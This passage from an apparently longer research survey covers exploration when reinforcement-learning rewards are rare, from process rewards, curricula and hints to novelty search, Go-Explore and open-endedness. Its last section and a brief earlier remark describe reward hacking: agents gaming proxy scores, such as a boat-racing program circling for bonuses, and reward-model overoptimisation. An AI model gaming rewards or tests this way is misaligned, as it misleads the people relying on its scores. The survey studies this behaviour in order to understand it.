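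Training sets contain many problems like this. In *LatentRevise*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) gave two models 32 attempts at each of about 14,000 competition-style maths problems. The model with 1.5 billion weights failed every attempt on 46.6% of the problems, and the one with 8 billion did so on 25.8%. But 32 failures don't show that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of failing 32 times in a row, and a 28% chance of failing 128 times. A set of "unsolved" problems therefore usually includes some that the model could solve with more attempts.

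*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives rare successes more weight in training. It normalizes advantages by the group's mean reward instead of the standard deviation, so a lone success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of 15 instead of 3.9. But it makes no update when every rollout fails, so it can't help a model reach its first success.

### Rewards for each step

Another idea is to use process rewards, which can credit the good steps in a failed attempt, whereas outcome rewards depend only on the final answer. Paying people to mark each step of a maths solution is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to compute the marks.

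In 2024 Amrith Setlur and colleagues defined a step's progress as the change it makes to the chance of eventual success. They measured this chance with a separate policy, the prover, instead of the model in training. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, give the formula for step i as

Vᵘ(first i steps) − Vᵘ(first i − 1 steps),

where Vᵘ is the prover's success rate when it continues from that point. If the prover reaches the right answer in 20% of its attempts before the step and 50% after it, the step's progress is 0.3. Training then adds a multiple of this number to the outcome reward. (The formula has the same form as potential-based shaping, with the prover's success rate as the potential.)

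Setlur and colleagues used the original model as their prover, giving it four tries at each problem and counting a success if any of them was correct. They noted that nearly every step scores zero if the prover is too strong or too weak. A very strong prover recovers from any mistake, so its success rate is about the same after a good step as after a bad one, while a very weak prover fails after almost any step. The prover also has to be reasonably similar to the model being trained.

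Prakash and Buvanesh tested this method and others on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, using a path-finding task. The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of length ten leading out from a central node, and has to write down the path from the centre to the end of a particular branch. A few lines of ordinary code can do this, but the model never produced a correct path.

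They trained the model in four ways. The first used only the outcome reward, and the second added Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards. The third, VinePPO, also scores each step by the change in the success rate, but uses the model being trained as its own prover. The fourth optimizes for at least one correct answer among several attempts, which should encourage the model to vary them. After training, all four models still solved none of the graphs. On a smaller task, with three branches of length three, the untrained model already succeeded about 20% of the time, and all four methods worked.

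The step rewards failed because they depend on whether complete solutions pass the final test. The success rate V is the share of continuations that pass. If none pass, V is zero before and after every step, so each step's progress is zero. These methods can therefore assign credit to steps only when some continuations succeed.

Prakash and Buvanesh then gave the progress method two provers with accuracies of about 65% and 85% on the task. Now 50% to 60% of the steps earned a nonzero reward. The model still solved none of the problems, and it often repeated characters or words until it ran out of space. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model. A step that improves a skilled prover's chances may not help a model that can't continue from there.

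The method for encouraging variety failed in a different way. When nearly all attempts fail, it puts a very large weight on the failed ones, which pushed the model so hard away from its own outputs that it repeated the same characters. The method failed even on graphs with five branches of length five, which the model could learn from outcome rewards alone.

More recent methods give feedback on every token (a word or part of a word). In one of these, a copy of the model is given the correct answer and supplies a target for each token that the model in training writes. Guo and colleagues tried it on problems that their models had failed 32 times. The smaller model's average accuracy on four maths benchmarks fell from 16.1% before training to 7.1%, and the larger one's fell from 18.2% to 16.1%. The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias, since targets from a model that has been given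 the answer aren't necessarily useful to one that can't solve the problem. Per-token feedback therefore has to suit the model in training, even when its source has the correct answer.

### Partial credit from separate tests

Programming problems allow another kind of partial credit, because a program usually has to pass many separate tests. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for the solutions, so that no model could have seen the answers. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

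Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with about 4 billion weights, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Rewarding it only for programs that passed every test had no effect. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 training steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Training succeeded when it started with the share of tests passed as the reward and then switched to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, but then the success rate climbed suddenly to nearly 100%.

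One likely reason partial credit wasn't enough is that a program can earn a lot of it without being close to correct. For example, if accepting the robot is the right decision in half the tests, a program that accepts every robot without reading the tape scores 50%. A model can also learn to game such a score.

The warm-up only had to get the model to write a program that passed every test now and then. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 768 programs. If one program in 1,000 passes every test, a little over half of these steps include at least one success for the pass/fail reward to reinforce.

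Whoever writes the tests has to know which tapes a program should accept, but doesn't need a program that accepts them. The partial credit therefore comes from the problem's specification, not its solution. A program can earn credit for passing three tests out of ten even if no program has ever passed all ten, which is why partial credit could get training started when VinePPO could not. A designer might give similar credit on the graph task for each correct connection in a path, but a path down the wrong branch would then earn nearly full marks.

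Partial credit didn't work for every puzzle. On a harder family, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a program that passed every test.

### Easier problems

Prakash and Buvanesh got their model to solve the graph task by changing only the training data. They made half of the training graphs smaller, with five branches of length five. The model learned to solve these and then the full-sized ones from outcome rewards alone.

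Not every kind of small graph worked. When the small graphs had two branches of length five, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which isn't enough for the full-sized graphs, which have ten. When the small graphs had five branches of length two, it learned to look the answer up in the list of connections. In both cases it mastered the easy half of the training set and made no progress on the hard half. But training worked when all three kinds of small graph were mixed with the full-sized ones, so the designer didn't have to know in advance which kind would help.

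Prakash and Buvanesh think that the right examples taught the model reusable skills, such as following a branch to its end and then going back to try the next. Choosing among a few such skills is a much smaller search than choosing among all possible sequences of tokens. The provers in their earlier experiment had gained their ability in the same way. One had trained only on graphs with five branches of length five, yet it solved about 65% of the full-sized graphs. This prover was a poor source of step rewards, but its training examples were the right ones for training the other model.

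Training problems of similar difficulty can differ in how much they help a model learn another task. Sun and colleagues trained a model on basic Manufactoria puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families that were about equally hard. After training on the family that involved matching patterns of colours, the model learned to solve nearly all the sequence puzzles. After training on the other, which involved reading the colours as digits of a number and comparing it with a threshold, its success rate on the sequence puzzles stayed low.

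Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that adding easier problems to training can even make a model worse at hard ones. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts. After training on these hard problems alone, it solved them in 13.6% of attempts. Adding an equal number of easier problems lowered this to 8.2%, and adding 1,000 easier problems to 256 hard ones lowered it to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems that already produce rewards and neglects the others. In a smaller experiment with one hard problem and one easy one, the easy problem interfered less when the two were on related topics.

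The two results are compatible. The same procedure solves Prakash and Buvanesh's small graphs and their large ones, while an easy maths problem may have nothing in common with a hard one. The models' starting points also differed. Qu and colleagues' model solved the hard problems in 0.57% of attempts when they retested it before training, so it could learn something from them without help, and interference could do more harm.

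Whoever picks the easier problems therefore needs to know something about how the hard ones work, though not their solutions. It is easy to make a graph problem smaller, but for an unsolved problem in mathematics, it may be hard to tell which easier problems have a related solution.

### Hints from a known solution

Qu and colleagues' method, POPE, uses solutions written by people. For each hard problem, it looks for the shortest opening section of the solution that lets the model, before training, reach the right answer at least once. It then trains the model on equal numbers of problems with and without this hint. The outcome reward depends only on the final answer, not on whether the model copies the human text.

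After training with hints, the model's success rate on the hard problems was 15.5% when tested without hints, compared with 13.6% after training without them. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rose more, from 32.9% to 42.5%. Hints also largely prevented the interference. With 1,000 easier problems in the mixture, the success rate was 14.0% after training with hints and 2.2% after training without them.

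Practising from the middle of a solution helps a model that has to start from the beginning. Qu and colleagues' explanation is that the model often goes back over earlier steps while it reasons, so it also learns how to succeed from points near the start of the problem. To test this, they told the model not to restate or rework any part of the hint. It then did better on problems with hints and worse on the same problems without them, as the explanation predicts.

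Training the model to imitate the complete human solutions worked much worse, with a success rate of only 2.0% on the hard problems. The solutions contained all the necessary steps, but their style was so different from the model's that imitating them disrupted its reasoning. So a complete solution may not help a learner much unless it comes in a form the learner can use.

A hint can also come from the final answer alone. *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) turns hard maths problems into easier formats. In one problem, the model must find the largest number of cells that can be cut along both diagonals on a 9 × 9 board without the board falling apart. The answer is 21, and the easiest version offers the choices 18, 21, 24 and 15. The next version has ten choices, and the one after that reveals part of the answer, such as "1_ _" for a problem whose answer is 101. Once at least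 half of the model's attempts at one version are correct, training moves on to the next, and finally to the original question.

A model that guesses among four choices is right 25% of the time, so 99% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain at least one correct answer. Using multiple choice therefore solves the problem of missing rewards, but it also rewards the bad reasoning behind lucky guesses. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model only on its correct solutions to four-choice questions slightly lowered its accuracy on separate hard problems, from 15.7% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning on those solutions together with solutions to the partly revealed version raised accuracy to 18.4%.

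They tested the full method on problems that a Qwen model had failed in all 64 attempts. Qwen went from 0% to 10.1%, and a smaller Llama model from Meta went from 0% to 8.6%. Ordinary GRPO, without reformulation, took Qwen to 6.4%, perhaps because of a few chance successes, but left Llama at zero. Llama's result is therefore clearer evidence that the reformulated problems supplied something that was missing.

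Some of the problems that models never solve are broken. Chen and colleagues started with 8,922 training problems that Qwen had failed 64 times. They had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, check whether each problem was complete and answerable, and it rejected about a third, some because they referred to missing figures. They kept only the 958 problems on which GPT-5.4's most common answer in three attempts matched the recorded one. This removed problems with wrong recorded answers, but probably also some sound ones that were too hard for GPT-5.4.

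Guo and colleagues use the recorded answer to repair failed attempts. Their method, LatentRevise, represents each token in the first 80% of an attempt as a list of numbers. It adjusts these numbers to make the correct answer more likely and the original ending less likely, then has the model continue from the revised text. It found at least one correct solution for about 40% of the problems that the smaller model had failed 32 times.

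Training on these solutions raised that model's average chance of solving a benchmark problem within 32 attempts from 46.7% to 53.5%. Without the pull towards the correct answer, the figure was 39.6%. It was 26.1% when Guo and colleagues removed a rule that keeps the numbers close to those of real words. Without that rule, the adjustments can encode the answer in the text in a form that isn't language.

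Both methods require a known answer. In these maths studies, the test compares the model's answer with a recorded one, so it is more like Simon's lock than the equation, and writing a hint from the recorded answer requires no further knowledge. Someone looking for a counterexample to Euler's conjecture in 1960 had a good way to test candidates, but no correct answer to place among three wrong ones.

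That person could have used LTE, the method that Tang and colleagues propose. When every rollout in a group fails, they collect the wrong answers and have the model try again with a hint to avoid them. Any new attempts that succeed replace failed ones in the original group. Training then makes the model more likely to produce these solutions without the hint, with a correction for its having written them with the hint. On average over six maths benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 5.0 points higher than one trained with ordinary GRPO, and 7.3 points higher than a version that made extra attempts without the hints.

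Ruling out a few wrong answers can help a lot because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the answers on the list make up 90% of its attempts. If it avoids them and its other answers keep their relative frequencies, its chance of success rises to 1%. A group of 16 rollouts then contains a success about 15% of the time instead of 1.6%. The only information added is which answers the test has already rejected.

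## Searching without scoring progress towards the goal

A list of rejected answers helps a language model by making it try something different. In 2008 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which rewards candidates only for being different, regardless of how close they come to the goal.

Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that scoring progress towards a goal can mislead a search, because the steps needed to reach the goal often don't resemble it. They give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To get free, they must first push their fingers together, which would lower a score for pulling them apart. A two-legged robot that can't yet walk soon falls over, so if it is scored on the distance it covers, it does best by falling as far as possible. Swinging its legs back and forth is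 a step towards walking, but a robot that tries this may fall sooner and score less.

Lehman and Stanley call these intermediate steps stepping stones. A designer who knows them can reward each one in turn, but the stepping stones to an ambitious goal may be unknown in advance. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its gradient reveals about how to reach it.

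### How novelty search works

The designer first decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the point where it ends up when its time runs out. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It runs every candidate in the current population and records its behaviour.
2. It gives each candidate a novelty score, which is the average distance from its behaviour to the k most similar behaviours in the population and in an archive of earlier candidates.
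3. It adds a candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
4. It makes the next population from altered copies of the most novel candidates.

In symbols, the novelty of candidate x is

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]/k,

where μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours. In the maze, "dist" is the squared distance between two end points. With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours stopped 1, 2 and 3 units away scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. A robot that stops in an empty corridor, 10, 11 and 12 units from its nearest neighbours, scores about 122, whether the corridor leads to the goal or away from it. As more robots stop in that corridor, the reward for stopping there falls.

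This differs from trying every candidate because a great many control programs make a robot stop at the same point, so there are far fewer behaviours than programs. Lehman and Stanley also used an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT, which starts with very small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so simple behaviours tend to come first. A walking robot has a limited number of simple ways to fall over, and once the search has found them, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

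### The hard maze

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a maze with dead ends near the goal, where a robot has to move away from the goal before reaching it. They ran NEAT 40 times with each of three scores, allowing up to 250,000 robots per run. Three runs solved the maze when the score was closeness to the goal (a later passage of the paper says four), and four did when scores were random. With novelty scores, 39 runs solved it, after about 35,000 robots on average.

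On an easier maze, rewarding closeness to the goal and rewarding novelty both worked in all 40 runs, though rewarding novelty was about three times as fast. On the walking task, which has no obvious dead ends, robots from novelty search covered an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for those rewarded for distance.

Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (*Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, 2022) rebuilt the mazes with a different kind of network and a simpler evolutionary algorithm. Novelty search solved their hard maze in 23 of 50 runs, while rewarding closeness to the goal never solved it. The advantage of novelty therefore seems robust, but the original near-perfect success rate may have depended on details such as NEAT. Their own method, which scatters "sugars" at random over the maze and rewards the first robot to reach each one, succeeded in 35 runs.

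### What the designer still supplies

Novelty search doesn't use the goal to score candidates, but the goal still affects the search in other ways. The program needs a pass/fail test to determine when to end the search, so it checks whether each robot stopped within five units of the goal. Each robot also has sensors that show the direction of the goal, whichever score the program uses. The designers chose to describe robots by their final positions, and the task is to reach a particular position.

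Lehman and Stanley varied this description to see how much it mattered. Recording a robot's position 200 times during its run, instead of once at the end, made no significant difference, and neither did most coarser descriptions. When they divided the maze into a four-by-four grid and treated all robots in the same square as identical, the search took about three times as long but still succeeded. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, however, just 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Robots equally far from the goal then count as the same even if they are on opposite sides of it, so the search can overlook a robot that has found the right corridor.

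The designer therefore had to know that location mattered, but not which route to take. Rewarding each stepping stone would require knowing more, but this is still knowledge about the problem. On the Trap score, describing each string by its number of ones leaves only 101 behaviours, and a search that spreads out across them will reach the all-ones string. If the best string were one with 50 ones, it would share its behaviour with about 10²⁹ others.

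Later work makes the same point about other tasks. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) notes that designers have to use what they know about the system and the task to tailor the description to the problem. *Agent Spaces* (2021) says that both what novelty search explores and the reward it ends up with depend on the practitioner's beliefs.

The space of behaviours can also be too large. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, so robots could wander off into empty space and keep finding new places to stop. Novelty search then solved the maze in only five of 100 runs. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) adds that novelty search can do badly when the description of behaviour includes features unrelated to the task.

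Lehman and Stanley concede most of this, writing that the novelty measure, like any other score, has to suit the domain, and that novelty search does not work for every problem. But they argue that physics and the robot's own body often limit the possible behaviours enough, and that rewarding closeness to the goal did no better in the open maze, succeeding in two of 100 runs. Where such limits are missing, they suggest setting a minimum standard that every candidate must meet, much as every organism must be able to reproduce. Setting that standard requires knowing something about what a useful candidate looks like.

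### Images that nobody was looking for

The other well-known evidence against objectives comes from Picbreeder, a website that Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe in *Picbreeder* as an experiment in collaborative evolution. A small neural network generated each image by calculating the brightness of every point from its coordinates. Users saw 15 images at a time, chose those they liked, and got a new set of altered copies. They could publish the results for others to build on. One line of images led from shapes like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish to a convincing skull, although the users who picked the early shapes weren't trying to make a skull.

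Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve six published images again with the same algorithm, this time scoring each candidate by its resemblance to the target. They made 20 attempts at each image.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful attempts out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
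| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

Each attempt could run for 30,000 generations of 150 images, or 4.5 million images. The line of descent that produced the Skull had taken 74 generations of 15 images, or 1,110 images.

The measure of resemblance compared the images point by point. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure would have made the results worse, because the early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye and such a measure would score them even lower.

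The comparison with human users is less fair than it looks, because users never had to find the Skull in particular. They published thousands of images, and Woolley and Stanley chose their targets from among those that had turned out well. Similarly, somebody wins most lotteries, but a person named in advance hardly ever does. Woolley and Stanley say that evolving the Skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a human. They think an algorithm should be judged by whether it keeps producing interesting things, as evolution does, rather than by whether it can produce the same thing twice. This standard may suit art or open-ended research, but it is of little use to someone who needs to solve one particular problem.

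Resemblance can also be a good enough signal for other search methods. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran et al., 2026) reports that gradient descent reproduces Picbreeder images well if someone fixes the network's structure beforehand. Quality-diversity methods, which keep the best candidate found for each kind of behaviour, also do better than evolving towards the target alone. So Woolley and Stanley's result shows that resemblance misleads the evolutionary algorithm they used, and perhaps others like it, but not that it misleads every method.

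Their second finding, which may hold up better, is that even the successful attempts produced networks with two to four times as many parts as the originals. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, Earle and colleagues' web page about their 2026 study, shows the effect of changing single weights in different networks that draw a skull. In the network that people evolved, changing one weight opens the mouth and changing another makes an eye wink. In a network trained by gradient descent, such changes wreck the image. This difference matters only to a searcher who wants to build on the skull.

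### Rewarding what an agent can learn

Novelty search compares candidates with each other. An agent in reinforcement learning can instead compare what happens with what it expected. One form of curiosity rewards the agent for its prediction errors, which draws it towards things it can't yet predict. But random noise produces prediction errors forever. If an agent watches a television whose dots turn black or white at random, it will guess each dot wrong half the time however long it watches, so it will keep being rewarded for watching.

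Learning progress avoids this by rewarding a drop in prediction error instead of the error itself. The agent can't get better at predicting the noise, so it soon gets no reward for watching it.

Researchers also use learning progress to choose an agent's next training task. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate on each task, one that responds quickly to recent results and one that responds slowly. The gap between them measures progress, so a fast average of 35% and a slow average of 20% give a gap of 15 points. The method adjusts the averages to give more weight to tasks with low success rates, then trains the agent mostly on the tasks with the largest gaps. A drop in performance also produces a gap, so the agent goes back to tasks it is forgetting.

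This requires a pass/fail test for every task. The gap is zero both for tasks the agent has mastered and for tasks it never solves, so learning progress can lead the agent to an unsolved task only through easier ones.

An agent can also make endless progress on things that don't matter. Zhang and colleagues imagine one that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. Each arrangement is new and learnable, but none leads to anything important.

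### Returning before exploring

An exploring agent may find a promising place and then fail to get back to it. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, identify two reasons. The agent may lose track of the place after its attention moves elsewhere, or the random actions it takes in order to explore may throw it off course on the way back. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, returns to it without exploring, usually by restoring a saved state of the simulator, and only then tries random actions. It adds any new kinds of situation to the archive. (Some self-modifying agents keep archives of their earlier versions in a similar way.)

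Ecoffet and colleagues tested how much returning to already-reached situations matters, using a simulated robot arm that gets a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. Go-Explore soon found ways to do this. Another agent used the same description of situations but was rewarded for reaching rarely visited ones. It had not put the object on the shelf even after 50 times as much experience.

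The archive can't store every possible situation, so Go-Explore groups similar ones together, and someone has to decide what counts as similar. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to explore many rooms and points are rare, Ecoffet and colleagues first shrank the screen image until similar scenes looked identical, which required no knowledge of the game. The agent scored 43,791 on average, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method. When they grouped situations by the player's level, room, position and keys instead, the score rose to 1,731,645, about 40 times as high and above the human record of 1.2 million.

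The second description gives no route through the game, but it includes a person's judgment that rooms and keys matter and most of the picture doesn't. Go-Explore doesn't measure distance from the end of the game, but it does use the game's score. When it finds two ways to reach the same kind of situation, it keeps the one with more points.

### Asking a model what is interesting

People seem to be good at picking out promising stepping stones. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013), a person looks at how several maze robots behave, picks the most promising ones, and lets novelty search produce variations on them. This solved the mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone. The person doesn't have to explain the choice, so the method can use what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. But people get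 tired, and a typical session of this kind lasts only 10 to 20 generations.

Zhang and colleagues, who include Lehman and Stanley, proposed using a language model to judge what is interesting instead. They argue that every formula for interestingness so far has rewarded things that fit the formula but aren't interesting, whereas a model trained on human writing has learned much of what people find interesting. Their system, OMNI, prompts the model with a list of what the agent can already do, to identify which other tasks would be worth learning. If the model labels a task boring, OMNI divides the chance of choosing it by 1,000.

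OMNI's experiments in a simplified version of the game *Minecraft* mixed 15 useful tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely hard ones. OMNI trained a better agent than methods that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone. But the boring tasks were repetitions of the useful ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. Recognising a repetition is easier than recognising a stepping stone whose value becomes clear only later.

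Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), uses a language model to generate tasks and write the code for each one, so it doesn't need a fixed list. A model then compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether it is interestingly different.

Earle and colleagues' 2026 study tested a model's taste more directly by replacing Picbreeder's users with Gemini 2.5, a Google model that can interpret images. Agents running on the model had no target. They chose which images to breed, published their favourites and rated each other's work. They produced recognisable cars and skulls, but Earle and colleagues found the human archive more evocative and diverse. People also made larger leaps between subjects. One human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while a comparable line from the model passed through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

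On a measure of how visually varied the images were, the human archive scored 0.681, the model in its default setting scored 0.614, and picking images at random scored 0.612. Giving the agents 1,000 different personalities raised the model's score to 0.665. On a similar measure based on captions, it slightly exceeded the human archive, with 0.734 against 0.730. Yet the archive made with these personalities contained many noisy patterns that people can't recognise as anything. In a run where the agents could remember their last ten steps, the top-rated images were all lids of soda cans, each with a perfect rating of 5. A model's judgement can therefore fail in the same way as the formulas it was meant to replace.

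Researchers now widely use language models in evolutionary search to choose candidates, judge how they differ and suggest changes to them. But Earle and colleagues still consider it an open problem to build a credibly open-ended artificial system, meaning one that keeps producing new and meaningful things as human culture does.

### Novel and learnable to whom?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition of open-endedness. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as designs or game strategies, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both

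- novel: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T); and
- learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Suppose the artifacts are aircraft designs. If they are learnable, a student who has seen 20 of them can predict the 30th better than a student who has seen ten. If they are novel, the student who has seen ten will always find some later design, perhaps the 50th, harder to predict than the 30th.

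Both conditions are needed to exclude the television. If it shows the same kind of noise forever, the observer eventually learns how often each dot is black, and after that nothing is new. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new kinds of noise, there is always something new, but what the observer has learned about earlier kinds doesn't help with the next.

The definition sets no goal, but it requires an observer and a way to measure that observer's errors. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of measure determines what counts as interesting. A mouse could learn nothing from the aircraft designs, and an alien who already knew everything about aircraft would find nothing new in them. The observer must also choose the measure without knowing the system, since otherwise almost anything could be made to qualify.

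By this definition, Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from, though only within Go. The paper also describes AdA, an agent that learned from a space of 25 billion simulated tasks, and says that its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

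The definition doesn't require the system to solve any particular problem. A system could produce surprising and learnable mathematics forever without finding four fifth powers that add up to another fifth power. If it did find them, someone would still need the test for Euler's conjecture to recognize them as a counterexample.

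## Scores that rise while the problem stays unsolved

A search can raise its objective and still leave the problem unsolved, because the objective isn't quite what people want. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles to collect bonuses instead of following the track. A better search helps when a program is stuck at a local optimum, but here it would only have found a faster way to collect bonuses. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

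### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′),

where J is the total reward that a policy can expect. An agent that switched from π to π′ would raise its score and do a worse job. If there is no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

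In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have the two rooms. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, at least if the robot never acts at random. A higher score means at least one more of those two rooms is clean, which makes up for a dirty kitchen.

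Whether a simplification is safe depends on what the rooms are worth. If they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, the owner can safely give one point for each room cleaned. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, this proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen.

Random behaviour makes the problem much worse. Suppose again that every room is worth 1 point and the proxy ignores the kitchen. One robot cleans only the kitchen every day, which earns the owner 1 point but scores 0 on the proxy. Another tosses two coins each morning, cleans the whole house if both land heads and otherwise does nothing. On average, it earns the owner 0.75 points and scores 0.5 on the proxy. The second robot therefore scores higher, although the owner is better off with the first.

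Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this happens with almost any proxy. Over all stochastic policies, meaning those that may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant, giving every policy the same value, or if both rank all policies in the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.)

The coin-tossing robot shows why. Cleaning everything is the best policy by both measures and cleaning nothing is the worst, so we can rescale each measure to give them scores of 1 and 0. A robot that cleans everything a quarter of the time and otherwise does nothing scores 1/4 on both scales. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 1/3 on the true scale and 0 on the proxy scale, so the mixture is worse on the true scale and better on the proxy. Whenever a policy has different scores on the two scales, some mixture falls between them, and the two measures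 rank that mixture and the policy in opposite orders. This can be avoided only if every policy has the same score on both scales, which makes the two rankings identical. A robot that has to choose afresh at every step can't always form such mixtures, but Skalse and colleagues reach the same result for it by a different argument.

Restricting the policies helps only if the restriction is severe. The theorem still applies to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, and to policies that act almost without randomness. With a finite set of policies, such as all those that never act at random in a finite environment, there is usually a useful proxy that differs from the true reward and is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original condition for this, requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each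 state) don't all lie on one line. For instance, if there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other, any unhackable proxy that isn't constant has to rank them the same way.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is too restrictive, because it rejects every proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues accept that it may be too strict, since it also counts harmless mismatches. For example, a robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would score badly on a dishwashing proxy, but no robot is likely to do this while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may also never be hacked in practice if the search doesn't reach the bad policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that people who optimise a proxy have to limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

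### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a proxy can be optimised before it stops tracking the real goal. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Checking its errors against human judgments is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights. They used its preferences to train smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

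They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. To measure how far each had moved the model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in the gold score was close to

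- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score peaks at d = 2, or picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the whole gain is gone, even though the proxy score has kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers, and the formula correctly predicted the results of a run with 60,000.

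Random error in the proxy doesn't seem enough to explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise both follow bell curves with the same spread, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy and never falls. The proxies must therefore have had some other kind of error, or noise that didn't follow a bell curve.

Larger proxies and more training comparisons both improved results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

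*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) looks at how data and optimisation limit each other. With a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies based on models of 0.6 to 4 billion, it finds that performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. More optimisation helps until K is about as large as log M, and after that only more comparisons help. They help very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion would only double the performance that the formula allows.

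### Scores for mathematical constructions

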